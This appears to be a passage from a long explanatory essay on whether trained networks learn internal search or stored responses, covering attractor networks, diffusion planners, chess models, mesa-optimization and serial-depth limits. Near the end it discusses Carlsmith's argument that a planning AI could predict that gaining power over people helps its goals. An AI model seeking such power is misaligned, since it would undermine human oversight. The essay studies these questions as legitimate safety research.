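The reviewers whose comments eLife published with the first version, in March 2026, doubted that Jensen and colleagues had found an attractor. One thought the trained networks ran too briefly to tell, and another asked whether a plan would survive without continuous input. In the hand-built model, if the reward input stops after the network has settled, the plan is lost and the activity spreads out again around the starting place. In the published version, Jensen and colleagues state that the model's stable states depend on the inputs. Under steady input, these states still fit the definition of an attractor. The trained networks, however, kept their plans after the reward input stopped, because they had to carry them out from memory.

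A more serious objection, from a reviewer, is that the reward inputs may already contain most of the plan, because they specify which places will be valuable and when. In the worked example they do not, since the reward marks only place 3 at step 2 and the network finds the intermediate step from its connections. But the model does leave out a large part of many planning problems. In chess, much of the difficulty is working out which future positions are good, and a network that received those values at every future step would have little left to compute.

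The second reviewer also pointed to the short planning horizons. Most experiments use six moves, although Jensen and colleagues ran the hand-built model with up to 32 and showed how one network could set intermediate goals for another. Small errors in the connections cause trouble over longer distances, because a weak false link between two distant places can produce a plan that jumps between them. The researchers reduced this problem by subtracting a small amount from every weight before adding noise.

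Jensen and colleagues expect that planning in unfamiliar environments will still require search, perhaps guided by a spacetime attractor. They also say that existing recordings cannot test the theory directly. One test they propose is to stimulate neurons that represent a place at a particular future step and see whether the animal becomes more likely to go there at that time.

### Planning by removing noise

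In machine learning, *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model to plan whole trajectories. A diffusion model learns to restore data corrupted with noise, so it can generate something new by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. The method is best known from image generators, which can also fill in a missing part of a picture (inpainting).

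Diffuser, a model by Janner and colleagues, treats a trajectory as a grid of numbers with one column for each moment, containing the state and the action. To plan a route, it fixes the first column to the present state and the last to the goal, and the network repeatedly removes noise from everything between them. Each step uses only nearby moments, so it can make only neighbouring parts of the path consistent, but many steps together produce a coherent route. For tasks with rewards instead of a fixed destination, Janner and colleagues use the same formula as planning as inference, and a second network pushes each step toward higher reward.

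Diffuser learned from recordings of an agent moving between random places in a maze and was then given particular goals. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, it averaged 119.5 across three mazes, while the best model-free method averaged 47. When the goal changed from one episode to the next, Diffuser averaged 129.4 and the model-free method fell to 16.9. Diffuser needed no retraining because the program only had to put a different goal in the last column. This makes it retargetable, meaning it can pursue a different goal when only the goal's representation changes.

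A hand-written planning routine given the maze's exact physics scored between 5 and 33. Such routines try out action sequences and keep those that turn out well, which works poorly when hardly any sequence earns a reward. Janner and colleagues also put Diffuser inside a conventional planning routine, using it only to predict what would happen, and it did no better than chance. Diffuser therefore succeeded because it generated the trajectory as a whole. It could also combine parts of the paths it was trained on. After training only on straight paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two straight paths where they crossed.

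Like a settling network, Diffuser improves a whole pattern through repeated local changes. But programmers wrote its cleaning loop, which runs for a fixed number of steps rather than until the network's state stops changing. The loop still isn't search, because it doesn't generate several plans and compare them.

Later systems often do better when programmers add such a comparison. Lu, Han and colleagues trained more than 6,000 models for *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) and found that generating several unguided plans and selecting one can work better than steering a single plan toward reward. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) describes a method that puts a full tree search around the cleaning process and outperformed existing methods on several planning tasks. Search may help partly because diffusion can settle on a route too early.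 *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) shows that Diffuser can get stuck on a wrong route chosen in the early steps, and it reports better results from keeping parts of the path open to revision.

An alternative to search is to generate short overlapping pieces of a path and join them. Planners that do this now perform much better than standard goal-reaching methods on large mazes whose full routes never appear in the training data. *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) improved one of these planners further by coordinating the starting noise of neighbouring pieces, without generating multiple candidates to choose between.

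Filling in a sequence as a whole also helps with text. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it may have to commit to a first step before working out the later ones. If many paths leave a junction and only one reaches the goal, the first step is hard to choose, but tracing the path back from the goal may be easy. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) found that diffusion language models can use this difference. They beat left-to-right models on Sudoku and on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number. On a trip-planning test, the strongest diffusion model did badly, largely because its answers were not in the required format.

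### "Implicit search" in chess

Chess is a harder test because an opponent replies to every move. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a small transformer called DiffuSearch to fill in a short future: its next move, the resulting board, the opponent's reply, the board after that, and so on for four moves in all. The future starts as blank symbols. Over 20 steps, the network fills in the symbols, keeps those it predicts most confidently and blanks the rest again. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, supplied the best move for each side in the training examples.

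Trained on positions from 100,000 games, DiffuSearch reached an Elo rating of 1995 in a tournament among the models in the study. A similar network that predicted only the next move reached 1467, and the same network with 100 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search reached 1469. DiffuSearch's 526-point lead over the version with tree search corresponds to scoring about 95 percent of the available game points. DiffuSearch also solved 58 percent of a set of puzzles, while each of the other two solved about 21 percent.

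Ye and colleagues conclude that implicit search can replace explicit search, but the tree search that DiffuSearch beat was weak. It had added only two points to the network it was meant to help. It relied on a second network to judge positions, and that network played badly when it chose moves on its own. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DiffuSearch would compare with a search that judged positions well.

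The study's variations raise a further doubt about whether DiffuSearch is searching. In the smaller experiment, with 10,000 games, a network that predicted only the next move matched Stockfish's choice 22.1 percent of the time. Adding Stockfish's future moves and boards to the training raised this to 41.3 percent. But when Ye and colleagues replaced the later moves with random legal ones and used the resulting boards, accuracy still reached 39.5 percent. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore did not require good future moves. It seems to have come mainly from learning how moves change the board, which could improve the network's judgement of the current position whether or not it uses predicted future positions when choosing a move.

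The predicted futures were also unreliable at that scale. The first move was almost always legal, but only half of the fourth moves were. Random guessing would have produced a legal move less than 2 percent of the time. With more training data, over 90 percent of the predicted boards were valid and matched the preceding move. More filling-in steps improved play only modestly, while more layers helped more, so much of the useful computation probably happens within each forward pass. Ye and colleagues did not alter a predicted reply to see whether the chosen move changed, which would have tested more directly whether the network uses its predictions.

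DiffuSearch is much weaker than the strongest chess programs. In an October 2026 comparison, *CHSM8* (2026) rated Google DeepMind's transformers, which choose moves without search, at 2403 to 2584 against Stockfish. Those networks were trained on ten million games, a hundred times as many as DiffuSearch. Programs with explicit search are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. These ratings come from different groups of opponents, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) warns against comparing chess ratings across scales, but the differences are too large for that to change the order.

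Ye and colleagues trained their network to write out the future, so we would expect its output to contain future moves. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) tested an image generator that had learned only to draw its own next move on a picture of the board. Probes on its internal activity predicted both the opponent's reply and the model's own following move. They did better than probes given a description of the board and the correct first move, so information about later moves was easier to read from the network's activity than from the board and first move alone.

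## The rival accounts: learned search and stored responses

DiffuSearch represents future positions because its designers trained it to write them out. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network could learn to search even if training rewarded only good answers. Opponents think training is more likely to produce a large collection of stored responses, because search takes too much computation. Both sides argue from what training favours, so their arguments apply even to networks whose internals nobody has examined.

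### Why training might favour search

Acting well in a hard environment means narrowing a huge number of possible actions down to a few good ones. Hubinger and colleagues measure this narrowing in bits, with one bit for each halving of the options. Training can narrow the options in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can narrow them when it faces a particular problem.

They give a simple model of the trade-off. Suppose an environment contains *N* different problems, each of which needs a completely different response, and training can supply *P* bits of selection in total. Building a network that can do *x* bits of selection for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of them. Training has to divide what remains among all *N* problems, while the network can apply its own *x* bits to whichever problem it faces. Each problem therefore receives

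(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training finds the *x* that makes this total largest.

As an invented example, let *P* be 10,000 and *f*(*x*) be 10*x*<sup>2</sup>. With 20 problems, the best *x* is 1, and tuning supplies 499.5 of the 500.5 bits for each problem, so search adds little. With 400 problems, the best *x* is 20, and search supplies 20 of the 35 bits for each problem. A network without search would have only 25. The more varied the environment, the less tuning each problem gets and the more useful a general ability to search becomes.

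Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful one seems to be that the problems have nothing in common. A chess player who has learned not to leave the queen undefended can use that lesson in millions of positions. If many lessons carry over, *N* is much smaller than the number of situations, and tuning achieves more than the formula implies. The formula also includes the effort of learning to search but leaves out the effort of searching, which they address only by noting in a footnote that limited computing power limits *x*.

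Their second argument is that training tends to produce simple solutions, and a search program can be a very short description of complicated behaviour. If every junction in a maze offers two ways on, a stored route through 5,000 junctions takes 5,000 bits. A program that can solve any maze stays the same length however long the maze is, so beyond some size it is shorter than the route. With enough pressure toward short descriptions, training on a single maze could therefore produce a network that solves all of them. This works only if the task has structure that a general method can use. Search doesn't help a network that has to memorise random labels, or one that plays tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules are enough for perfect play.

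Training might also favor search when the environment includes people. People plan, so a system that predicts them well may need a way to work out what someone with a given goal would do. It could then use the same method to choose its own actions. Hubinger and colleagues suggested this with reinforcement learning mainly in mind, but it applies at least as well to language models, which learn by predicting what people write.

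Hubinger and colleagues' main precedent for learned search is evolution. Plants respond to their surroundings in ways that evolution tuned in advance, whereas humans can work out what to do in places where no human has lived before. But evolution could shape the brain only through DNA, which is far too small to specify every connection, and this limit favored compression. Ordinary training lacks that pressure because gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts each weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues point out this difference, and it makes the human case a weaker guide to what training will produce.

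### Searching without listing whole solutions

The number of possible plans grows too fast for any network to list them all, but a capable searcher may not need to. NicholasKees and janus describe several ways to shrink the problem before searching. Chess masters remember positions from real games better than novices do because they see familiar groups of pieces as single units, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Thinking in these larger units leaves fewer combinations to consider, and a larger share of them are sensible positions.

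A searcher can also start from what every solution must include. Almost any long journey involves booking a flight and getting to an airport. A traveller who has noticed this can treat getting to the airport as a smaller problem and solve it in the same way. Such constraints are worth learning because they are useful for many goals.

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher johnswentworth (2022) bases the case for learned search on general problem-solving methods. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of problems and returns a plan for solving it. Listing actions and checking their consequences is one very inefficient way to do that. Another is to ignore some of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls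 gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests which corridors to try first. This method works wherever the exit is, so a network that had learned it could produce rules of thumb for new goals without further training.

A learned search that solves subproblems has to accept different targets, such as the airport first and then the departure gate. NicholasKees and janus infer that even a network trained toward a single final goal may be retargetable, with the target stored separately from the machinery that pursues it. They also expect training to favour separate modules because, as with code divided into functions, a change to one part is then less likely to break the others. But they admit that nobody knows what form a target would take inside a learned search.

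The inference is weaker if the final goal never changes during training. Training could then add shortcuts that help with that goal and no other. If someone later replaced the goal, the shortcuts would remain and still favour actions that suited the old one. How well the network could be retargeted would depend on how strongly the shortcuts influence its choice of actions.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "search". A person solving a hard problem may consider only a few dozen possibilities and spend most of the time on subproblems and analogies. johnswentworth counts this as a central example of search, while others reserve the word for processes that evaluate many candidates. Under Taufeeque and colleagues' definition, a solver that compares partial plans is searching, but one that derives its only plan directly from the constraints is not.

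### Direct and amortised optimization

The opposing view is easiest to state with a distinction from Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay he wrote at the AI company Conjecture. A direct optimizer works out the best response to the present situation when the situation arises. If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* in situation *s*, it computes

*a*\* = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> *R*(*s*, *a*),

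which means the action with the highest value. Monte Carlo tree search approximates this, and with more time it can look further ahead.

An amortised optimizer does the expensive work beforehand. Training takes many situations *s<sub>i</sub>* with good responses *a<sub>i</sub>* and adjusts the weights *φ* of a network *f<sub>φ</sub>* to make its errors as small as possible:

*φ*\* = argmin<sub>*φ*</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> error(*f<sub>φ</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>*), *a<sub>i</sub>*).

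In a new situation, the network only has to compute *f*<sub>*φ*\*</sub>(*s*), which takes a single forward pass. The term "amortise" comes from accounting, where it means to spread a cost over many uses.

A comment on Millidge's essay gives an example from language models. Suppose developers have a reward model, a second network that scores answers. They can have the language model write a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization. Or they can use the same scores to train the language model until its first answer usually scores well. The first method requires extra computation for every question, while the second does most of it during training.

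Unlimited computing power would let a direct optimizer find the best possible answer, but it would only make an amortised one a perfect predictor of the answers in its training data. A chess program with tree search needs only the rules and enough computation, whereas an amortised player needs millions of games. Millidge also imagines asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. The internet contains only people's guesses about what such a book might say, so a better predictor would produce better guesses. The example fits today's models less well, since developers also train them by reward on problems whose answers a computer can check. Another comment similarly argues that reinforcement learning in general can use extra computing power to generate new experience, which may include solutions that nobody had found before.

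Most practical systems combine amortisation with explicit search, as AlphaZero does with its network and tree search. People seem to do something similar, relying on habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and planning when a task is new and they have the energy. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine the two but rely mostly on amortisation, because it takes much less compute to run, though he says he is highly uncertain.

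Calling a network amortised describes how it learned to produce its answers but leaves open how it computes them. The function that best fits the training data might itself contain a search, which would make the network a mesa-optimizer. The stored-response view therefore also depends on the claim that training usually finds a function that requires less computation than search.

### Why a short program may not win

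The argument for that claim starts from a weakness in the compression argument, which takes into account a program's length but not its running time. A program that cracks a password by trying every possible string takes only a few lines, but it could run for centuries. Programmers like short programs because people have to write and check them. But a neural network's designers usually fix its number of weights and the computation in each forward pass before training. A shorter description of the same behaviour therefore doesn't make the network smaller, and any layers it uses for searching are unavailable for other work.

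Training therefore favors the weights that perform best within a fixed budget, and a large set of good rules of thumb may beat a search that can examine only a few possibilities. NicholasKees and janus similarly note that a short program might rediscover the best chess openings by searching, but one that looks them up in a book runs much faster.

Hubinger and colleagues accepted much of this. They thought many models in 2019 were probably networks of highly tuned heuristics, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. They also expected a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimization, and conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem never contains an optimizer. Their argument for search was strongest in games such as chess and Go, where they thought a plain network might have to learn something like a tree search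 to play well. Google DeepMind's chess transformers have since reached high ratings without an explicit search procedure, although they may have learned to search internally.

Even when a network compares plans, the comparison may contribute only a small part of the choice. Ten decisions with ten options each allow ten billion plans, so choosing one takes about 33 bits of selection. If the network can compare only 100 plans, the comparison supplies fewer than 7 of those bits. The other 26 or so come from whatever proposed those 100 plans. Such a network would be searching, but most of its skill would come from stored knowledge of what a promising plan looks like. The comparison could still be valuable, since the best of 100 decent plans may be much better than the first.

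How much stored knowledge can achieve depends on the task. *Searching for Search (old)*, an early draft of the essay by NicholasKees and janus, compares three cases. A climber on a hill with a single peak can reach the top by always stepping upward, without considering other routes. A cryptographic hash scrambles data so thoroughly that no guess gives a clue about any other, so the only option is to try one input after another. A maze falls between these cases because it has plenty of structure, but a promising corridor may still lead to a dead end. According to the draft, more search is also likely where an opponent punishes mediocre moves and where the system has time to think.

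Whether training produces search also depends partly on whether a little search is better than none. Training changes weights in small steps and keeps changes that improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues recognise that it might never reach a good search routine if most of the routine has to be in place before it helps. Search is easier to learn in chess, because looking one move ahead already helps and looking two moves ahead helps more. Puzzles and board games are thus among the likeliest places for learned search to appear. Finding it there would show that training can produce search, but would be weaker evidence that training usually does.

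### How many steps fit in a forward pass

A limit on serial computation also constrains search in transformers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit by breaking a network into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and counting the operations in the longest chain where each has to wait for the one before. By this measure, adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten steps, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

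For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, they calculate that a forward pass over a text of *T* words or word fragments needs at most

11,322 + 20 × log<sub>2</sub> *T*

steps. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. The number sounds large, but each step is a single piece of arithmetic, and one line of reasoning may take a great many of them. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20. A longer prompt gives the model much more to do in parallel but hardly any more time to think.

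A table of stored responses, one for every possible input, could in principle replace even a very long computation. The table's depth as a circuit would be roughly proportional to the length of the input, however long the original computation was, but its size would grow exponentially with input length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such tables by considering only circuits of reasonable size. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently can't be solved by any shallow circuit of that size, including planning when actions have partly random results. The researchers conclude that a network with limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in a single forward pass. Their theorem concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't determine how many moves ahead a particular model can look.

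A fixed number of layers can look far ahead if the work runs in parallel. For example, on a map of places joined by one-way roads, a network might have recorded for each place which others are within four moves. One more layer can then merge the records of all the places within four moves of a starting point, which gives every place within eight. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with *k* layers, for *k* of at least three, can look ahead 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> moves by this kind of method. Ten layers are therefore enough for 129 moves, and twelve for 513.

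That result shows what suitable weights could do, but training might not find them. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) provides some evidence that it can. Small transformers trained on the right examples learned to merge paths in this way, with the representation of each place storing the places reachable from it. But they had difficulty with larger maps, and neither using bigger models nor letting them write intermediate steps removed the difficulty.

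Merging also requires a representation of every place from the start. The prompts in these studies listed all the roads, but a chess position does not come with a list of the positions that could follow. There are far too many to represent at once, so a chess network would have to construct the ones it considered. Merging also determines where each road can lead without forming separate plans and scoring them, so it can serve the same purpose as a search without meeting the definition that Taufeeque and colleagues use.

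The compression argument is also weaker for a standard transformer, where each layer has its own weights. If a search needs to evaluate positions at 20 successive stages, and an evaluator takes a million weights, such a transformer has to learn 20 million weights. A recurrent network, or a transformer built to run the same layers repeatedly, could reuse the same million. NicholasKees and janus note that without shared weights the description of a search becomes long, which removes much of its advantage over stored responses. The problem is smaller for parallel work, because a transformer applies each layer's weights to every token in the text. A learned search in a standard transformer is therefore more likely to be broad and shallow than to follow one line of play for many steps.

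Millidge thought these features of current networks made it quite hard for a powerful optimizer to form inside one. One reader replied that this assumes too much about what a direct optimizer needs. The reader argued that nobody knows all the ways a network without loops could search, and that language models imitate human planning well enough to suggest that something similar happens inside them. Another reader answered that training on such a scale could produce heuristics that merely look goal-directed. The path-merging result gives the first reader's view some support, because merging paths is a way to look ahead in far fewer steps than following each path in turn.

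### Search written out in text

Language models now do much that looks like search. Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering, in which a model may try an approach, detect that it fails and go back to try another. Supporters of the learned-search view can fairly say that the computation that search requires has not prevented this. Developers now spend heavily on running models as well as training them, so the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues thought would favour heuristics have partly changed. Hubinger and colleagues also predicted that search would be more likely in a system that could save intermediate results, which a chain of thought lets a model do.

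The other side can reply that this search happens in text, across many forward passes. Ma and Sojoudi show that each pass may need to do very little. They studied depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end, then backs up to the last place with an untried exit. A transformer that writes down each place it visits needs only two layers to do this, because the text records where it has been and each forward pass only has to choose the next move. They also proved that training on suitable examples teaches a two-layer transformer to search this way, even on maps it has never seen. This proof does not cover the deeper networks that look many moves ahead within a pass.

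A model can search in the text it writes while each forward pass supplies something close to a stored response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a transformer can carry out a sufficiently long series of dependent steps only through the text it writes, because nothing else takes information from its last layers back to its first. Better answers after longer thinking don't show that the model contains a separate goal that someone could replace. In some systems, an outside program generates several answers and a scorer picks the best, so the search is again an explicit procedure.

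This division of labour depends on the architecture. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that the number of steps a model can take between pieces of readable text has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows its number of layers. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in computational depth. Designs that feed internal activity back into the model in place of words could greatly raise this limit. A model that did this 1,000 times could do about 1,000 times as much serial computation without writing anything down, and the argument from limited depth would be much weaker.

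### What each view predicts

If a network searches by comparing plans, its activity should represent plans it later rejects, along with scores for their expected results. Changing a score should change which plan the network follows, and if the search can be retargeted, changing the goal should too. A network that instead works through constraints and subproblems might represent threats, bottlenecks and intermediate goals but few complete plans, so failing to find a list of candidate plans would be evidence only against the simpler search that compares them.

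A network of stored responses should contain many detectors for particular kinds of situation, each favouring certain actions. Several actions may be active at once, as in the tic-tac-toe network, but their strengths should depend on features of the present situation and not on predictions of each action's results. Changing the goal should redirect the network only if it learned responses for the new goal in training. A network trained on many goals may have done so, since it can store different responses for each.

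Behaviour on unfamiliar problems should also differ. Millidge expects amortised systems to stay close to what they did in training, while a direct optimizer with enough computing power can do things quite unlike anything it did before. A commenter objected that this describes how well current networks generalise, not a property of amortisation itself. Success on a new problem is weak evidence of search if the problem has familiar parts. For example, a new chess position may contain a pattern that appeared thousands of times in training.

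A network's failures may distinguish the two accounts better than its successes. A network that searches to a limited depth should fail when the solution lies too many moves ahead, even if the problem looks ordinary, while one that relies on stored responses should fail when the problem looks unfamiliar, even if the solution is only two moves long. Extra time before acting should help a recurrent network that searches and do little for one that only recalls. But extra time could also help a network that settles gradually into an answer without searching, and a mixed system might recall answers to easy problems and search only on hard ones.

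## How settling differs from searching

A settling network increases a measure of fit, so it is optimizing even without an explicit search procedure. The textbook chapter *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems* treats even memory retrieval as finding near-optimal solutions under many constraints.

Settling can match a simple search step for step. Suppose the units in the Necker cube network are either fully on or fully off, with weights of 2 for support and −3 for conflict. One unit is off while its three neighbours and one of its rivals are on. Its total input is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 + 0.1 = 3.1, so it switches on. A programmer could write a routine that scores the whole pattern with the unit off, scores it again with the unit on, and keeps the better pattern. The second score is higher by exactly 3.1, so the routine also switches the unit on. If the routine and the network visit the units in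 the same order, they pass through the same states and give the same answer. Any difference between them must therefore lie in how they reach that answer. The routine generates candidate patterns, scores them and selects one, while the network's units only add up their inputs.

### One maze, three mechanisms

For example, an agent might start at S in a ring of eight places. It can reach the goal, G, in three moves through A and B, or in five the other way round, through C, D, E and F. At each step, it can move to a neighbouring place or wait.

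A breadth-first search explores every place one move away, then every place two moves away, and so on. From S it reaches A and C, then B and D, then G. It keeps a map, a queue of places still to explore and a record of how it reached each place, so it can trace its route back from G through B and A. It holds alternative routes as separate entries in memory. After two rounds, B stands for an unfinished route through A, and D for an unfinished route through C. The search ranks routes by length and checks each new place against a goal stored separately from the map.

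A table of best moves needs only one entry for each place except the goal, G, such as "at S, go to A" and "at A, go to B". It contains no map and no separate record of where G is. The process that filled in the table may have compared the two routes, but the agent doesn't generate or score alternatives when it acts.

A settling network built like the spacetime attractor needs 40 units, one for each place at each of five future steps. Its connections encode the map, and the goal arrives as input to the units for G. Suppose this input multiplies the activity of those units by 10, and every place starts with equal activity. The network updates the steps in order from the first to the fifth and then back to the first. After one pass, the activity at step 1 is 0.60 for A, 0.29 for waiting at S and 0.11 for C. After a second pass, the figures are 0.84, 0.14 and 0.01.

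Both routes are present during the first pass, but they share units. For example, the unit for still being at S after one move is part of plans for both routes. The short route wins because an agent that takes it can be at G for steps 3, 4 and 5, while an agent on the long route gets there only at step 5. The scoring of these rewards is spread across the network, and no unit adds them up for a whole route.

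### A wall, a new goal and more time

Suppose a wall now separates A from B. If someone deletes the connection between them from the map, the breadth-first search finds that A is a dead end and reaches G the other way. With the old map, it returns a route through the wall. The agent with the table walks to A and keeps trying to enter B. The settling network also plans through the wall unless something changes its connections or suppresses the blocked move, as happened in the networks that Jensen and colleagues trained on changing mazes.

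Even with a correct map, the settling network could have trouble with the wall. Only one of the 171 possible sequences of five moves and waits from S ends at G. If reaching the goal multiplies a sequence's weight by 10, exact inference gives the successful one a probability of 10/180, or about 6 percent. A network that approximates this inference would probably stay near the start. With the 49,000-to-1 advantage that Jensen and colleagues gave the goal in one task, the probability would be 99.7 percent. Useless routes can slow down a breadth-first search, but they don't make it less likely to find the one that works.

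If the goal moves to E and there is no wall, the route through C is shorter. The search needs only a new goal to check for, and the settling network needs only its reward input at E. The table still sends the agent to G. A bigger table could hold a move for every combination of place and goal, which takes 56 entries, or 504 to cover every version of the ring with at most one wall. An agent with that larger table would behave the same as one that searches. But such a table soon becomes impossible to build for larger maps, because a ten-by-ten grid has 180 connections, so it has 2<sup>180</sup> possible arrangements of walls.

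Extra time does not change the table's answer. The search needs enough time to reach the goal, but running it longer does not improve the result because the first route it finds is already the shortest. If it stops after two rounds, it has no basis for choosing A over C. The settling network favours A after one pass, and favours it more strongly with further passes until it settles. However, extra time cannot extend its plan beyond five steps, because it has no units for a sixth. The search can continue until it runs out of memory.

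Some changes depend on what the agent does. For example, a door may open only after the agent has picked up a key. A search can handle this by treating each place as two separate states, one where the agent has the key and one where it doesn't. Jensen and colleagues suggest that in a settling network, activity representing the agent at the key could lift the inhibition on going through the door at a later step, but they have not built such a network.

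### Which differences survive

Search and settling differ most clearly in how they represent alternative routes. A breadth-first search stores the routes separately, and it still has a record of how it reached D after it chooses the route through A. In the settling network, the routes overlap while they compete, and the losing route has almost disappeared by the time the network settles. A recording of the network's activity made only at the end would show a single plan and no sign of competition.

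The two mechanisms also score routes differently. In both, the goal is separate from the map and can be replaced without changing it. But in the settling network, the connections that encode the map also help determine which route the network settles on, so there is no separate evaluator that could be taken out and used to score a route of our choosing.

Settling and searching are harder to tell apart by whether the work is serial or parallel. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes a network that plans by spreading activity through a learned map. In a simple version, activity would start at G and halve with every move away from it. A would have an activity of 1/4 and C 1/16, so an agent at S could go to A, its more active neighbour. This achieves what a breadth-first search does, but in parallel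 and without a queue or a list of routes. Networks can also consider one future at a time. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) models an agent that imagines sequences of its own actions before it moves, and learns when doing so is worth the time.

Some search procedures can get stuck, just as settling can. The hand-built network of Jensen and colleagues can stay on a longer route if it starts close to it, whereas a breadth-first search cannot. But a routine that started with the five-move route and tried to improve it by changing one place at a time would also get stuck, because any such change would require a jump between places that are not neighbours.

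### Selection and control

Abram Demski proposed a broader distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. A selection process constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is and tries again, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world, and every decision matters because it affects which options remain. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. It excludes thermostats and plants, and it would also exclude a missile that tracked its target with a simple model but steered by formula. Demski thought systems start to look like agents before they begin to search.

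A controller can contain a selection process. A chess program is a controller during a game because it cannot take its moves back, but it selects each move by examining many possibilities. Our maze agent is also a controller with a selection process inside it if it uses breadth-first search. If it uses the table, it is only a controller, although a selection process may have produced the table.

The settling network is harder to classify. Its intermediate states have no consequences in the world and only the final one matters, which fits selection. But it doesn't construct complete options one after another and evaluate each. Demski's central example of selection is simulated annealing, a procedure that makes small random changes to a candidate and gradually reduces the randomness. Smolensky's circuit network settles in much the same way, so it is hard to count annealing as selection but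 not settling.

In a reply, *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, johnswentworth argued that it matters more whether a process works on the world or on a model of it. To find the heaviest rock that weighs no more than a given weight, one can compare real rocks on a balance, or weigh them all once and compare the numbers in a spreadsheet. The procedure can be the same, but one can also use the spreadsheet to answer later questions about the rocks, including ones nobody had thought of when weighing them.

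By this standard settling belongs with search, because the network and the breadth-first routine both use a map of the maze. The map lets both cope with a new goal, but it also makes both vulnerable to errors in the map, whereas a feedback controller often works well without an accurate model. The distinction is not entirely sharp. One commenter, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, pointed out that even a thermostat could be said to use a very abstract map with only two states.

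### Does planning need more than simulation?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the argument that highly capable AI agents with problematic objectives would have reasons to seek power over people. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed a draft, wanted to know what role planning played in this argument and what counted as planning. He compared two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one that runs a tree search before moving and one that plays whatever its network recommends. Garfinkel thought that only the version with tree search was planning in the strict sense, because more time would improve its move.

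He accepted that a single forward pass might plan in a looser sense if it did something roughly equivalent to a tree search, but thought this would take a huge number of layers. Another participant replied that designers can run the same layers repeatedly, and that a search gets much of its benefit from the first few positions it examines.

Carlsmith favoured the looser sense, in which a system plans if something like a simulation takes place and the output depends on it in the right way. He understood Garfinkel to also require a lasting improvement in the agent's policy. He suggested distinguishing the two senses by giving the agent the same input twice and asking whether the simulations it ran the first time could improve its performance the second time.

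Garfinkel's remarks fit the requirement that further thought can improve the present decision without any new learning. He doesn't seem to have meant that the improvement must last. AlphaGo, his own example of a planner, would fail that test because its weights stay fixed while it plays. If someone cleared its search tree and showed it the same position again, it would have to start over.

| Definition | Breadth-first search | Table of best moves | Settling network |
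|---|---|---|---|
| Search, for Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes | No | Doubtful, since no route has a value of its own |
| Selection, for Demski | Yes | No | Partly |
| Search in a map, for johnswentworth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output depends on simulation, for Carlsmith | Yes | No | Yes, on a broad reading of "simulation" |
| More thought improves the decision | Until it finds the goal | No | Until it settles |
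| Planning improves the policy lastingly | Only if it saves the result | No | Only if it saves the result |

The broad reading seems fair for the settling network in the maze, because its units represent future places, its connections represent the possible moves between them, and its first move depends on the future it settles on. It would not be fair for the tic-tac-toe network, which settled on a move based on features of the present board.

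Carlsmith thought that lasting improvement would bring dangers of its own, because a system could change its behaviour without receiving new data. But he was mainly interested in simulation. A system that models the consequences of its actions could predict that gaining power would help it reach its goals, even if it learned nothing lasting from the simulation.

### What the evidence has to decide

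Much of this disagreement is about words, but four questions about a trained network are not. One is whether it holds a plan that steers its actions. An observer could predict the table-based agent's whole route by reading the entries in order, but changing the entry for B would affect only what the agent does at B. In the search and the settling network, by contrast, a change that spoils a later step can alter the first move.

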